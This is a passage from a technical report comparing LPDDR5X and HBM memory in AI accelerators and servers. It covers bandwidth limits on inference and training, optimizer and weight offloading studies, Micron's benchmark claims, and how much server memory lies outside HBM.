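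The AI200 has barely entered the market. On November 17, 2026, Qualcomm announced that selected customers could evaluate it through Cirrascale, a cloud provider. Qualcomm's revenue from AI data centers was still zero in June, according to TelecomTV's *Qualcomm flexes its AI infrastructure muscles*. The company has since forecast $650 million in data-center sales for one quarter, but CNA's *Qualcomm shares slide as smartphone weakness clouds growth push* reports that custom chips for large cloud companies come first and that sales of AI accelerators will grow in 2027. Meta's widely reported agreement with Qualcomm is for a CPU.

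Qualcomm's AI250 will replace LPDDR5X with a design that stacks memory and processing circuits on top of each other. Qualcomm presents this as an alternative to HBM and expects to ship samples in mid-2027.

### How the designs make up for low bandwidth

Intel and Qualcomm rely first on width. Crescent Island has a 1,280-bit memory interface, two and a half times as wide as Grace's, according to Hardwareluxx's *Intel GPU D-Series* (2026). With LPDDR5X at 9.6 gigabits per second per pin, the peak is

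1,280 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 1,536 GB/s

Photographs of the circuit board, described in Tom's Hardware's *Intel leans on LPDDR5X to dodge global HBM crisis*, show places for 20 memory packages, twelve around three sides of the processor and eight on the back. At 64 bits each, the packages make up the 1,280-bit interface. The article's bandwidth estimate of under 1 TB/s was based on an assumed interface half as wide, and Intel's official figure has since replaced it.

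Designers can also put more static RAM (SRAM) on the processor die. SRAM stores each bit in a small circuit of transistors instead of a capacitor. It is much faster than DRAM but takes up far more silicon per bit. The second MTIA has 256 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 2.7 TB/s, 13 times that of its LPDDR5. The chip can keep data it uses repeatedly in SRAM, so it reads from the slower memory less often. TweakTown's *Meta's next-gen in-house AI chip is made on TSMC's 5nm process* quotes Meta as saying that the large SRAM keeps the chip well used even when it processes few requests at a time.

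SRAM helps much less with a large language model. In the 70-billion-weight example, 256 MB holds less than 0.2% of the 140 GB of weights, so the chip must still read almost all of them from LPDDR for every token. Crescent Island's largest cache has only 32 MB of SRAM, and Mohan and Jiang call it a "bandwidth filter". The cache can hold a block of weights that several cores need at the same moment, so that the chip fetches the block only once, but it is too small to hold the whole model until the next token.

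Batching spreads the cost of each read over many users. Crescent Island can perform about 850 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. With one-byte weights, each weight needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The number of requests that must share each read before arithmetic becomes the limit is therefore

1,300,000 ÷ 1,536 ÷ 2 ≈ 420

where 1,300,000 is Intel's figure for FP8 in billions of operations per second. Nvidia's Rubin GPU needs about as many. Tom's Hardware gives it 17.5 petaflops, and its HBM4 delivers 19.2 TB/s, which works out to about 460 requests. Crescent Island is thus no more short of bandwidth for its arithmetic than Rubin is. It is a much smaller processor, with about a thirteenth of Rubin's speed on both counts, and in its largest version it has two-thirds more memory.

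Intel has two other ways to cope with low bandwidth, according to HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X*. It aims the card mainly at prefill, where bandwidth matters less. For decode, it proposes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, one read of the large model's weights produces several tokens.

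### The bandwidth limit on generation speed

Without speculative decoding, the need to read the weights for every token limits how fast any single user can get an answer:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Google's Ironwood, a TPU with 192 GB of HBM3E and 7.37 TB/s, makes a useful comparison with Crescent Island because the 140 GB model fits on a single chip of either kind:

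Crescent Island: 1,536 ÷ 140 ≈ 11 tokens per second

Ironwood: 7,370 ÷ 140 ≈ 53 tokens per second

An AI200 card would have the same limit as Ironwood if its chips shared the weights evenly and lost no time exchanging results. The second MTIA can't hold the model's 140 GB of weights. They would fit if compressed to one byte each, but the chip would generate fewer than three tokens per second. The same compression would double the other chips' limits.

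Real speeds are lower, because memory rarely reaches its peak bandwidth and the chip also has to read the KV cache. Suppose again that each user has a 50 GB cache. A 480 GB Crescent Island card has room for the weights and six caches, and would need to read 440 GB to generate one token for each user. It could do that 3.5 times a second, for a total of 21 tokens per second. Ironwood has room for only one such user, but could generate up to 39 tokens per second. Batching doesn't reduce cache reads, so when conversations are long, the larger memory lets the card serve more users at once but doesn't let it produce more text overall.

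LPDDR is more competitive for mixture-of-experts models, which need all their weights in memory but read only some of them for each token. A model with 400 billion one-byte weights that uses 20 billion per token would fit on one 480 GB Crescent Island card, which could generate up to 77 tokens per second. Just storing the weights would take three Ironwood chips. The advantage shrinks with batching, because different requests need different weights and the card ends up reading most of the model.

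The makers' claims about model size concern only memory capacity. Intel says one card supports models with up to 300 billion parameters (weights). If the model uses all of them for every token, at one byte each, the bandwidth limit is five tokens per second. Hardwareluxx notes that Intel does not state how far the weights must be compressed.

### Which of them could train a large model

Memory capacity would not prevent any of these machines from training. The 70-billion-weight model needs 840 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state. Eight of Intel's 160 GB cards hold 1.28 TB, which leaves some room for activations, and a rack of 72 second-generation MTIA chips holds 9.2 TB. An AI200 rack could hold the same kind of data for a model with more than three trillion weights.

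Training also takes far more arithmetic than answering questions, and the chips have to exchange gradients at every step. According to Meta (2026), the programs that exchange data on GPUs use circuits that training also needs, which slows both. To avoid this, Meta gave the MTIA 300, which it designed for training, 16 separate communication engines. These sit next to the HBM and can add up incoming gradients. The older MTIA chips had much less bandwidth and could do far less arithmetic, and Meta replaced them with an HBM design when it wanted to train. They are the least likely of the three to train a large model, although Meta's choice proves only that HBM was better for training.

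Crescent Island is a more serious candidate. Its number formats include BF16, a 16-bit format that developers commonly use for training, and its ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is close to Rubin's. A rough estimate for the 70-billion-weight model shows what would be involved. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so 15 trillion tokens require

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

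If 1,000 cards sustained 40% of Intel's peak figure, the run would take about 140 days. A thousand Rubin GPUs at the same percentage of peak would need about ten days. If the cards had to do all the arithmetic in 16-bit, their run would probably take at least twice as long.

PCIe would slow the run but might not stop it. If each server of eight cards holds one copy of the model and each step covers four million tokens, the arithmetic for a step takes about 3.2 seconds. Each card then sends roughly 35 GB to average its share of the gradients with the other servers, which takes just over half a second at 64 GB/s. This assumes that the network between servers can keep up with PCIe and that the operator divides the model by layers, so the cards within a server exchange little data. With 10,000 cards, the arithmetic would take a third of a second per step, less than the exchange. Slow links therefore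 limit how much a developer gains by adding cards, which matters most for the largest models.

Crescent Island could therefore plausibly train a moderate-sized model and fine-tune larger ones. Training a leading model on it is much less plausible, because each card has a thirteenth of a Rubin's arithmetic throughput. The estimate assumes that the card reaches 40% of Intel's theoretical peak. Intel does not appear to have published a training result, and independent tests must wait until more people have the card.

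The AI200 is harder to judge, because Qualcomm's specifications don't include its arithmetic speed. It has ample memory, and its Ethernet connection lets one machine write directly into another's memory, a method that training clusters also use. But the software Qualcomm describes is for inference, and Qualcomm is the source of every performance figure. Benchmarks from Cirrascale's customers could be the first independent evidence, though probably only for inference.

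A developer could still use any of these accelerators for the inference involved in training. In reinforcement learning, LPDDR accelerators could generate the model's attempts at each task while a smaller number of HBM accelerators updated the weights. The developer would have to copy the new weights to the LPDDR machines regularly, but that takes far less communication than exchanging gradients at every step.

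## What LPDDR5X adds to training and inference: the experiments

Experiments on Grace superchips suggest that LPDDR5X can replace HBM for data the GPU needs only occasionally, such as the optimizer state in training, and for up to about a tenth of the data it reads constantly. If much more than a tenth of the constantly read data is in LPDDR5X, the GPU spends most of its time waiting. Nearly all the published tests used the GH200, and the training tests used at most 16 superchips, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs.

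### Moving the optimizer state out of HBM

Training usually takes more than the 12 bytes per weight in the earlier example, because most developers use mixed precision. The GPU does its matrix multiplications with 16-bit weights, but the optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy, since many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) counts 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer state, which consists of the master copy and Adam's two running averages at 4 bytes each.

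A GH200 with 96 GB of HBM can therefore hold the training data for

96 GB ÷ 16 bytes = 6 billion weights

If the 12 bytes of optimizer state are in LPDDR5X, only 4 bytes per weight remain in HBM, and the ceiling rises to

96 GB ÷ 4 bytes = 24 billion weights

The optimizer state for 24 billion weights takes 288 GB, which only the 480 GB version of Grace can hold. Neither ceiling leaves room for activations. In Lian and colleagues' tests, the largest model that fitted without offloading had 3.5 billion weights.

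Offloading the optimizer state also means moving the optimizer's work to the CPU. ZeRO-Offload, an older system designed for PCIe servers, carries out each training step as follows:

1. The GPU runs a batch of text through the model. This is the forward pass, which produces the activations.
2. In the backward pass, the GPU works back from the last layer to the first and calculates the gradients. It sends them to the CPU's memory in groups as they become ready.
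3. When all the gradients have arrived, the CPU checks them for invalid numbers and scales them down if they are too large in total.
4. The CPU reads the master weights and running averages from its memory, calculates the new values and writes them back.
5. The CPU sends the new weights to the GPU in 16-bit form, and the next step begins.

The optimizer update suits a CPU because it takes only a few operations per weight regardless of batch size, while the work in the forward and backward passes grows with the number of tokens.

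### The time each step takes

For a model with 24 billion weights, the cost of offloading consists of the transfers over NVLink-C2C and the optimizer's use of the CPU's memory. SuperOffload sends gradients and weights in 32-bit form, so 96 GB crosses the link in each direction. On a GH200 with 480 GB of LPDDR5X, Micron measured 346 GB/s to the CPU's memory and 334 GB/s back:

96 ÷ 346 + 96 ÷ 334 ≈ 0.56 seconds

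For each weight, the optimizer reads 16 bytes (the gradient, the master copy and the two averages) and writes 12. That is 28 bytes for each of 24 billion weights, or 672 GB. At the 384 GB/s peak of the 480 GB version, the update takes

672 ÷ 384 = 1.75 seconds

Lian and colleagues' own optimizer program for Grace updated 8 billion weights in 0.608 seconds, which scales to 1.8 seconds for 24 billion. The close match suggests that memory bandwidth limits the speed. The CPU's arithmetic is not the limit, because at perhaps 15 operations per weight it would take Grace little more than a tenth of a second.

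*Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* reports 486 GB/s for a 480 GB machine, which casts some doubt on the 384 GB/s peak. However, *Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (2024) also describes the largest version as slower. At the 512 GB/s peak of the faster versions, the update would take 1.3 seconds, still more than twice as long as the transfers.

The GPU's own computing time depends on the batch size. Eight sequences of 1,024 tokens make 8,192 tokens, and each token takes six operations per weight. At 239 teraflops (trillion operations per second), the speed SuperOffload reached with a smaller model, the GPU needs 4.9 seconds.

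| Part of the step, 24 billion weights | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes on the GPU | 4.9 s |
| Transfers over NVLink-C2C, both directions | 0.56 s |
| Optimizer update in LPDDR5X | 1.8 s |

If these parts run one after another, the step takes 7.3 seconds and the GPU is idle for a third of it. If the CPU works while the GPU is busy, the GPU's work determines how long the step takes, and offloading adds almost no time. With a quarter of the batch, the GPU would finish in 1.2 seconds and then wait for the CPU's memory. Real times are somewhat longer because the transfers and the optimizer share LPDDR5X bandwidth.

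The same transfers would take 3.5 seconds over PCIe at the 55 GB/s that Micron measured on its DDR5 server, or half that in 16-bit form. The link can therefore be the bottleneck on a PCIe server, while the LPDDR5X itself limits offloading on a GH200.

### SuperOffload

Lian and colleagues found that ZeRO-Offload left the GH200's GPU idle for 40 to 50% of each step. One cause is the check in step 3, which makes the CPU wait for every gradient before it starts updating. SuperOffload starts the update as gradients arrive, on the assumption that they will pass. A separate process checks them later, and if they fail, the system reverses the update and either repeats it with corrected gradients or skips the step.

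The assumption is usually right. In a test with a 175-billion-weight model on 16 superchips, SuperOffload often had to reverse updates in the first 1,000 steps, but only 93 times in the next 79,000. Each reversal took about two seconds.

The last gradients cause another delay because they belong to the model's first layers, which the GPU needs at the start of the next step. This leaves no time to send them to the CPU and back, so SuperOffload keeps the optimizer state for these layers in HBM. It also moves data in blocks of 64 MB, since small transfers can run as slowly as 50 GB/s. Finally, it converts numbers between 16-bit and 32-bit form on the GPU, which doubles the bytes sent over the link but takes about half as long as sending 16-bit numbers and converting them on the CPU.

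The researchers added these changes one at a time while training a 5-billion-weight model:

| Version | Throughput |
|---|---|
| Baseline, similar to ZeRO-Offload | 116 teraflops |
| With an optimizer program written for Grace | 128 teraflops |
| With number conversion on the GPU | 144 teraflops |
| With updates that start before the check | 209 teraflops |
| With the last groups kept in HBM | 239 teraflops |

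Letting the CPU and GPU work at the same time brought the largest gain, 45%, as the estimate above would lead one to expect.

SuperOffload also trained much larger models than ZeRO-Offload on the same hardware. The third column below is the memory that SuperOffload's largest model needs at 16 bytes per weight.

| Superchips | Total HBM | Memory needed | Largest model, SuperOffload | Largest model, ZeRO-Offload |
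|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 GB | 400 GB | 25 billion weights | 15 billion |
| 4 | 384 GB | 800 GB | 50 billion | 20 billion |
| 16 | 1.5 TB | 3.2 TB | 200 billion | 20 billion |

Each model that SuperOffload trained needs at least twice the available HBM. The single-superchip result is slightly above the calculated ceiling of 24 billion weights because SuperOffload can move gradients and some of the weights to LPDDR5X as well. On 16 superchips, the best system without offloading could train a model of at most about 45 billion weights. Holding the 200-billion-weight model entirely in HBM would take at least 34 GPUs with 96 GB each, so in these tests LPDDR5X replaced HBM that the developer would otherwise have had to buy.

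SuperOffload was also faster than training on the GPU alone, by up to 67% on one superchip. Moving the optimizer state frees HBM for activations, which the GPU would otherwise have to discard and recompute, losing about a third of its throughput. The optimizer update also no longer uses GPU time. Part of this advantage comes from testing on a single GPU that was short of memory. But on 4 and 16 superchips, SuperOffload beat two common systems that divide a model among GPUs, Megatron by up to 83% and ZeRO-3 by up to 37%.

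The freed memory is most useful for long texts. With a million-token sequence, a 7-billion-weight model needs 2 TB for activations and 112 GB for everything else. With SuperOffload, eight superchips trained a 13-billion-weight model on million-token sequences at 55% of the GPUs' peak speed.

Lian and colleagues ran all the competing systems on GH200s, so their results do not show whether LPDDR5X is better for offloading than DDR5 with the same link. Offloading also works without a superchip. In *OOM* (2026), four H100 GPUs train a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion weights. Training it takes about 2 TB of memory at 16 bytes per weight, and four standard H100s have 320 GB of HBM, so the CPU's memory holds most of the data. The same software runs on four RTX 4090s, which are consumer graphics cards without HBM.

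### Why these tests do not settle frontier training

Training a model requires enough computing power as well as enough memory to hold it. Training a 200-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Sixteen superchips that each sustained 239 teraflops would need about 150 years to do this, but they could fine-tune the same model on 100 million tokens in under nine hours. Offloading on this scale therefore mainly helps developers with few GPUs adapt existing models, which is one of the uses Lian and colleagues have in mind.

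The fourfold increase in model size on a single GH200 does not carry over to a large cluster, because a developer of leading models needs thousands of GPUs for the arithmetic anyway. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights, gradients and optimizer state take 16 TB, at 16 bytes per weight. Divided evenly among 10,000 GH200s, that is 1.6 GB of each GPU's 96 GB of HBM, and offloading the optimizer state would free only 1.2 GB. Developers often keep several copies of some of this data to reduce communication, so the real saving can be larger.

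Storing activations is a more promising use of LPDDR5X at that scale, because dividing the optimizer state among more GPUs doesn't shrink them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an attempt to offload activations over PCIe, which failed because the forward pass produced them about six times faster than PCIe could carry them. A faster link alone would not have solved the problem, because eight GPUs offloading together would have sent about 3 TB/s to the CPUs' memory, more than a server with two DDR5 CPUs can accept.

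That 3 TB/s is 375 GB/s per GPU. The GH200 comes close, with 346 GB/s in Micron's test. In a GB200 superchip, two GPUs share one Grace and would send it 750 GB/s, well above the peak bandwidth of Grace's memory. Vera's 1.2 TB/s would be enough for two such GPUs, but Rubin GPUs compute faster and so would produce activations faster. An operator could still offload some of the activations and keep or recompute the rest.

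No one seems to have published a test of either kind of offloading on thousands of superchips, and the companies that train leading models on GB200 and GB300 racks do not appear to have disclosed how they use the LPDDR5X. The most useful evidence would come from running the same large training job with and without the LPDDR5X, on the same number of GPUs.

### Keeping weights in LPDDR5X during inference

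Inference puts more demand on LPDDR5X than the optimizer does, because decode rereads the weights for every token. *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* shows how large the slowdown can be in a matrix multiplication test. The GH200 reached 612 teraflops with two 4 GB matrices in HBM, but about 58 when one of them was in LPDDR5X.

Most of that loss was avoidable. Copying the matrix into HBM first would have taken about 0.01 seconds, and the multiplication itself takes 0.3 seconds. The GPU needed about 3 seconds because its large shared cache does not store data from LPDDR5X, so the GPU had to fetch the same parts of the matrix many times. Software written for ordinary GPU memory can therefore make LPDDR5X look worse than it is.

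Saxena, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *BOOST*, wrote software that reads both memories at once. On their GH200, the GPU got about 3.6 TB/s from HBM and 376 GB/s from LPDDR5X, a ratio of roughly ten to one. If the data are split in the same ratio, both memories finish together and their bandwidths add up. The best split in practice put one page in twelve in LPDDR5X. The researchers then compared three configurations running Llama 3.3 with 70 billion one-byte weights:

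| Memory used | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.6 GB of HBM | 6 | 222 | 27.1 ms |
| 91.2 GB of HBM | 10 | 344 | 29.0 ms |
| 81.6 GB of HBM and 9.6 GB of LPDDR5X | 10 | 359 | 27.9 ms |

The extra 9.6 GB of LPDDR5X raised throughput by more than half, slightly more than the same amount of HBM did. This is the clearest case of LPDDR5X substituting for HBM. But 9.6 GB is only 2% of the LPDDR5X on the superchip, and using a much larger share would have slowed the GPU down.

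The gain was so large because the weights fill most of the HBM, so a little more memory leaves much more room for KV caches. Across the main tests, throughput rose by 31% on average, mostly because of the added capacity. With the number of requests held constant, the time per token fell by 4.3%. Prefetching, the usual method, copies data from LPDDR5X into HBM shortly before the GPU needs it. It made each token 6% slower because the copying used up HBM bandwidth.

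The potential gain from this technique is smaller on newer superchips. Saxena and colleagues calculate that the GPUs in a GB200 can get only about 3% as much bandwidth from LPDDR5X as from HBM. They project that throughput could nearly triple on future systems where the ratio approaches 40%, and they mention Vera as a CPU that could enable this. But the ratio on Vera Rubin is only 2.3%, because its link carries 900 GB/s to two GPUs whose HBM4 delivers a combined 38.4 TB/s.

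When a model is much larger than the HBM, the operator must put more than the ideal share of the data in LPDDR5X. *DAK* (Lin, Guo and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-weight model with two-byte weights that serves 32 requests of 1,024 tokens each. On a GH200 with 96 GB of HBM, 40% of the data, or about 60 GB out of 150, has to go in LPDDR5X. At the rates Saxena and colleagues measured, reading those 60 GB takes 0.16 seconds per token, while reading all 150 GB from HBM would take 0.04. The model runs on one GPU instead of two, but at about a quarter of the speed it would reach with enough HBM.

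Lin and colleagues' software reads LPDDR5X directly instead of copying the data to HBM first, and it was up to three times faster than other offloading systems on the GH200. They did not compare it with a GPU that has enough HBM for the whole model, so the results show only that their method is better than other ways of offloading.

LPDDR5X is more useful for storing models that are rarely requested. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three weeks of requests to 89 models at Alibaba and found that the median active model was idle for 96% of the hours. Keeping such models in HBM wastes that memory, but loading them on request makes users wait. The C2CServe system keeps the weights in LPDDR5X and streams them to a slice of the GPU when a request arrives. The delay before an idle model could respond was up to 7.1 times shorter than with existing systems.

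The slices have separate compute and HBM but share the link to the CPU's memory. When two models ran at once, their combined throughput was 28 to 42% lower than the sum of their throughputs when run alone, and the loss grew with the size of the models. Luo and colleagues reduced the loss by scheduling requests more carefully. Even so, a superchip that can store many models in LPDDR5X cannot run them all at full speed at the same time.

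### Micron's benchmark claims

Micron's headline result is that a GH200 ran Llama 3 70B with more than five times the throughput of a DDR5 server with the same type of GPU. The two systems differed in more than their memory, and the link alone could account for the result. With two-byte weights, the model takes 140 GB, so at least 44 GB doesn't fit in the GPU's 96 GB of HBM and has to cross the link for every pass through the model. Using Micron's transfer rates and 4 TB/s for the HBM, one pass takes

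GH200: 96 ÷ 4,000 + 44 ÷ 334 ≈ 0.16 seconds

DDR5 server: 96 ÷ 4,000 + 44 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.82 seconds

The ratio is 5.3, close to Micron's figure, although the calculation leaves out the type of CPU memory. It assumes two-byte weights and transfers that don't overlap with reads from HBM.

Micron also ran a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on the CPUs alone. The DDR5 server generated tokens 1.7 times faster, although its memory had less bandwidth. Micron attributes this to the Intel processor's higher clock speed and larger cache. The LPDDR5X system did 10% more work per watt. Neither this test nor the 70B test isolates the effect of the memory, but both suggest that LPDDR5X's main advantage is lower power use. In the 70B test, the LPDDR5X drew 60% less power than the DDR5, though the LPDDR5X figure again depends on Nvidia's power model.

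Micron advertises that its 256 GB SOCAMM2 module shortens the time to first token, the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the start of the answer. According to HotHardware, Micron claims that 2 TB of memory per CPU cuts this wait by a factor of 2.3 compared with 1.5 TB for a context of 500,000 tokens, and that the wait is one second for a million tokens. HotHardware does not report which model, GPU or number of users the claims refer to.

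The one-second figure almost certainly assumes that the server has already processed the text and saved its KV cache. Processing a million new tokens with a 70-billion-weight model takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or eight seconds on a Rubin GPU at its full 17.5 petaflops. The model also has to compare the tokens with one another, which would add much more time. A saved cache for a million tokens would take up about 156 GB, going by Saxena and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.3 70B, and Vera's link could deliver that in under 0.2 seconds.

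The factor of 2.3 is plausible for the same reason, but only for certain workloads. At 78 GB per conversation of 500,000 tokens, 1.5 TB holds 19 caches and 2 TB holds 26. If 25 users take turns, the larger memory can keep every cache, while the smaller one must discard some and recompute them when those users return. With 15 users, both configurations have enough room, and the larger modules would help little or not at all. With several hundred users, neither configuration could hold most of the caches. Micron's claim is therefore evidence that extra LPDDR5X can avoid a lot of recomputation when the caches only just exceed the available memory, but operators can't assume the same gain for other workloads.

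## How much AI server memory lies outside HBM

In Nvidia's GPU systems, other DRAM makes up between 45% and 83% of the memory capacity. The comparison below measures this as

share outside HBM = other DRAM ÷ (HBM + other DRAM)

with all amounts in bytes. It leaves out caches, solid-state drives and the memory on network cards.

| System | HBM | HBM bandwidth | Other DRAM | Bandwidth of other DRAM | Share outside HBM |
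|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 480 GB LPDDR5X | 0.38 TB/s | 83% |
| GB200 NVL72 | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 17 TB LPDDR5X | 14 TB/s | 56% |
| GB300 NVL72 | 20.7 TB | 576 TB/s | 17 TB LPDDR5X | 14 TB/s | 45% |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, as announced | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 54 TB LPDDR5X | 44 TB/s | 72% |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, as reportedly reduced | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 27.6 TB LPDDR5X | 44 TB/s | 57% |
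| Vera CPU Rack, recommended configuration | none | none | 200 TB LPDDR5X | 300 TB/s | 100% |
| Intel Crescent Island, one card | none | none | 160 GB LPDDR5X | 1.5 TB/s | 100% |
| DGX B300, eight GPUs with x86 CPUs | 2.3 TB | 62 TB/s | 2 TB DDR5 | 0.82 TB/s (calculated) | 47% |

The GH200 figures come from Nvidia's March 2025 datasheet, and the announced Vera Rubin figures come from the November 28, 2026 copy of its rack page. The reduced configuration, with eight 96 GB modules per CPU, is a GF Securities estimate that Nvidia has not confirmed. Intel's card was available only as samples in October 2026, and its row excludes the host server's memory.

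Rounding and check bits hardly affect these shares. Nvidia rounds the GB300 rack's HBM down to 20 TB, which would make the share 46% instead of 45%. If Vera stores check bits the way Grace does, the usable share in the announced rack is 71% instead of 72%. The buyer's choice of configuration matters much more. A GH200 with 144 GB of HBM and 120 GB of LPDDR5X has 45% of its memory outside HBM, so GH200 configurations alone span the whole range.

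The share of memory outside HBM has both fallen and risen between generations. It fell from 83% to 56% with the GB200, because two GPUs shared one Grace CPU and each GPU had almost twice as much HBM. It fell again, to 45%, with the GB300, which has more HBM but the same amount of LPDDR5X. Vera Rubin raised the share by tripling the LPDDR5X and leaving the HBM unchanged. With the reported cut, Vera Rubin's share is almost the same as the GB200's, although its rack has over 50% more of both kinds of memory.

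The share of memory outside HBM can differ between a whole site and its GPU racks. For the GPU racks at a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, Nvidia lists 12 PB of HBM4 and up to 30 PB of LPDDR5X, which puts up to 71% outside HBM. A smaller site with ten Vera Rubin racks with the reduced memory would have 207 TB of HBM and 276 TB of LPDDR5X, or 57% outside HBM. Adding one CPU rack with the 200 TB that Nvidia recommends would raise that share to 70%. Ordinary servers that store or prepare data would raise it further, so any figure for a site depends on which machines count as AI servers.

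### Capacity against bandwidth

LPDDR5X holds 72% of the bytes in the announced Vera Rubin rack but supplies only about 3% of the combined memory bandwidth:

44 ÷ (1,400 + 44) ≈ 3%

Dividing a memory's capacity by its bandwidth gives the time it takes to read all of it once, which indicates how often a processor can reread the same data.

| System | Share of bandwidth outside HBM | Time to read all the HBM | Time to read all the other DRAM |
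|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 | 9% | 0.024 s | 1.3 s |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2.4% | 0.023 s | 1.2 s |
| GB300 NVL72 | 2.4% | 0.036 s | 1.2 s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, as announced | 3% | 0.015 s | 1.2 s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, as reportedly reduced | 3% | 0.015 s | 0.6 s |
| Vera CPU Rack, 200 TB | 100% | no HBM | 0.7 s |
| Intel Crescent Island, 160 GB | 100% | no HBM | 0.1 s |
| DGX B300 | 1.3% | 0.037 s | 2.5 s |

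The GPUs in these systems can read their entire HBM between 27 and 68 times a second, and decode needs that speed. Reading all the LPDDR5X once takes more than a second in most of these systems, so LPDDR5X suits data that the GPU needs only every few seconds or less often. The uses Nvidia lists in its June 2026 datasheet for Vera fit this description: offloading KV caches, running several models and staging data before the GPU needs it.

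LPDDR5X's share of memory capacity fell from 83% in the GH200 to 45%, then rose to 72% in the announced Vera Rubin rack. The time to read all the LPDDR5X stayed close to 1.2 seconds throughout, because Nvidia increased its capacity and bandwidth together. Vera Rubin's larger pool can therefore hold more models or paused conversations, but the GPUs can't read all of it any more often.

The reported cut would reduce the rack's total memory by more than a third without reducing its bandwidth, so reading the smaller pool would take half as long.

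Crescent Island, which uses LPDDR5X as its main memory, falls between the two groups. Reading all 160 GB takes a tenth of a second. That is several times longer than a GPU takes to read its HBM, but less than a tenth of the time needed to read the LPDDR5X beside a Grace CPU. So LPDDR5X can serve as slow bulk storage in one machine and working memory in another.

The bandwidth shares also depend on the specification used. LPDDR5X's share in the GB200 rack is 2.4% based on Nvidia's current page, but would be 3.1% with the older figure of 18.4 TB/s for LPDDR5X, which the server maker Giga Computing (2025) also lists. For Vera Rubin, the share was 2.7% before the September cut in HBM4 bandwidth that TechRadar reported. These are all peak rates, and the links in a Vera Rubin rack can carry only 32 TB/s of the LPDDR5X's 44 TB/s to the GPUs.

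### DDR5 servers have large pools too

AI servers had large amounts of memory outside HBM long before they used LPDDR5X. Nvidia shipped one version of its eight-GPU DGX A100 server with 320 GB of GPU memory and 1 TB of system memory, so 76% of the total was outside HBM. Its eight-GPU successor, the DGX H100, has 640 GB of HBM, and Nvidia lists 2 TB of system memory in 32 modules, so the share is again 76%. Both servers have a larger share of their memory outside HBM than the announced Vera Rubin rack.

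The share dropped to 47% in the DGX B300 because the HBM more than tripled while the standard system memory stayed at 2 TB. Nvidia lists 2.3 TB of HBM in the user guide (eight GPUs with 288 GB each) but 2.1 TB in a datasheet from February 2026, without explaining the difference. The lower figure would put the share at 49%.

Owners can change this share considerably. According to the user guide, they can expand the DGX B300's system memory on site to 4 TB with 128 GB modules, which would put 64% of its memory outside HBM. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) describes a server with the same number of B300 GPUs that accepts up to 8 TB of DDR5, which would raise the share to 78%. Before SOCAMM2, replaceable memory already made a server's total memory hard to predict from its number of GPUs.

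Adding modules to these servers can reduce bandwidth. The DGX B300 has two Intel Xeon 6776P CPUs. Each has eight memory channels that run at up to 6,400 megatransfers per second, according to heise online's *Intel presents the processor for Nvidia's DGX B300*. With 64 data bits per channel, the peak for the server is

2 × 8 × 64 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 819 GB/s

Kingston's *Intel® Xeon® 6 Processor Platform (Birch Stream)* specifies that, for this family of CPUs, memory speed drops to 5,200 megatransfers per second with two modules on each channel, which reduces peak bandwidth to 666 GB/s. The 4 TB upgrade needs two 128 GB modules on every channel, so reading all the system memory once would take more than six seconds.

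How much CPU memory an AI server needs is partly a matter of opinion. In a brief that promotes its Xeon 6 CPUs, Intel recommends twice as much CPU memory as GPU memory, mainly to hold a model's weights before the server sends them to the GPUs. A server built this way would have two-thirds of its memory outside HBM. With eight 288 GB GPUs, it would need 4.6 TB of CPU memory, more than Nvidia offers in the DGX B300. The ratio of CPU to GPU memory is far below Intel's recommendation in the GB300 rack and above it in the announced Vera Rubin rack. Intel has an interest in recommending a lot of CPU memory, and Nvidia evidently thinks less is enough for many buyers.

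The DGX B300 and the GB300 rack use the same generation of GPU and have similar shares of memory outside HBM, so they differ mainly in how the GPUs reach that memory. The rates below are calculated from peak specifications, assuming that each GPU in the DGX B300 reaches the CPUs over 16 lanes of PCIe 5.0.

| | DGX B300 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory for each GPU | 256 GB DDR5 | about 236 GB LPDDR5X |
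| Rate to each GPU when all GPUs read at once | 64 GB/s | about 194 GB/s |
| Rate to one GPU when the others are idle | 64 GB/s | up to 384 GB/s |
| Time for each GPU to read its share, all at once | 4 s | 1.2 s |
| Coherent access to CPU memory | no | yes |

The DGX B300, which uses DDR5, has slightly more CPU memory per GPU than the GB300 rack, but the GB300's GPUs can read CPU memory three to six times faster. PCIe limits the read speed in the DGX B300, because its eight connections together carry at most 512 GB/s, well below the DDR5's peak bandwidth. In the GB300 rack, the bandwidth of the LPDDR5X limits the read speed.

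Coherence also lets the CPU and GPU perform atomic operations on the same data, as Nvidia explains in a post on the GH200. In an atomic operation, a processor reads a value, changes it and writes it back without interference from other processors, so the CPU and GPU can both add to the same counter without losing an update. Nvidia describes Vera as the only CPU with a coherent connection to Rubin GPUs, so buyers who combine Rubin with x86 CPUs give up that advantage.

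### LPDDR demand across the market

Most published evidence on the market as a whole comes from demand forecasts. These forecasts cover the whole LPDDR family and count memory that companies want to buy, which may differ from what they receive.

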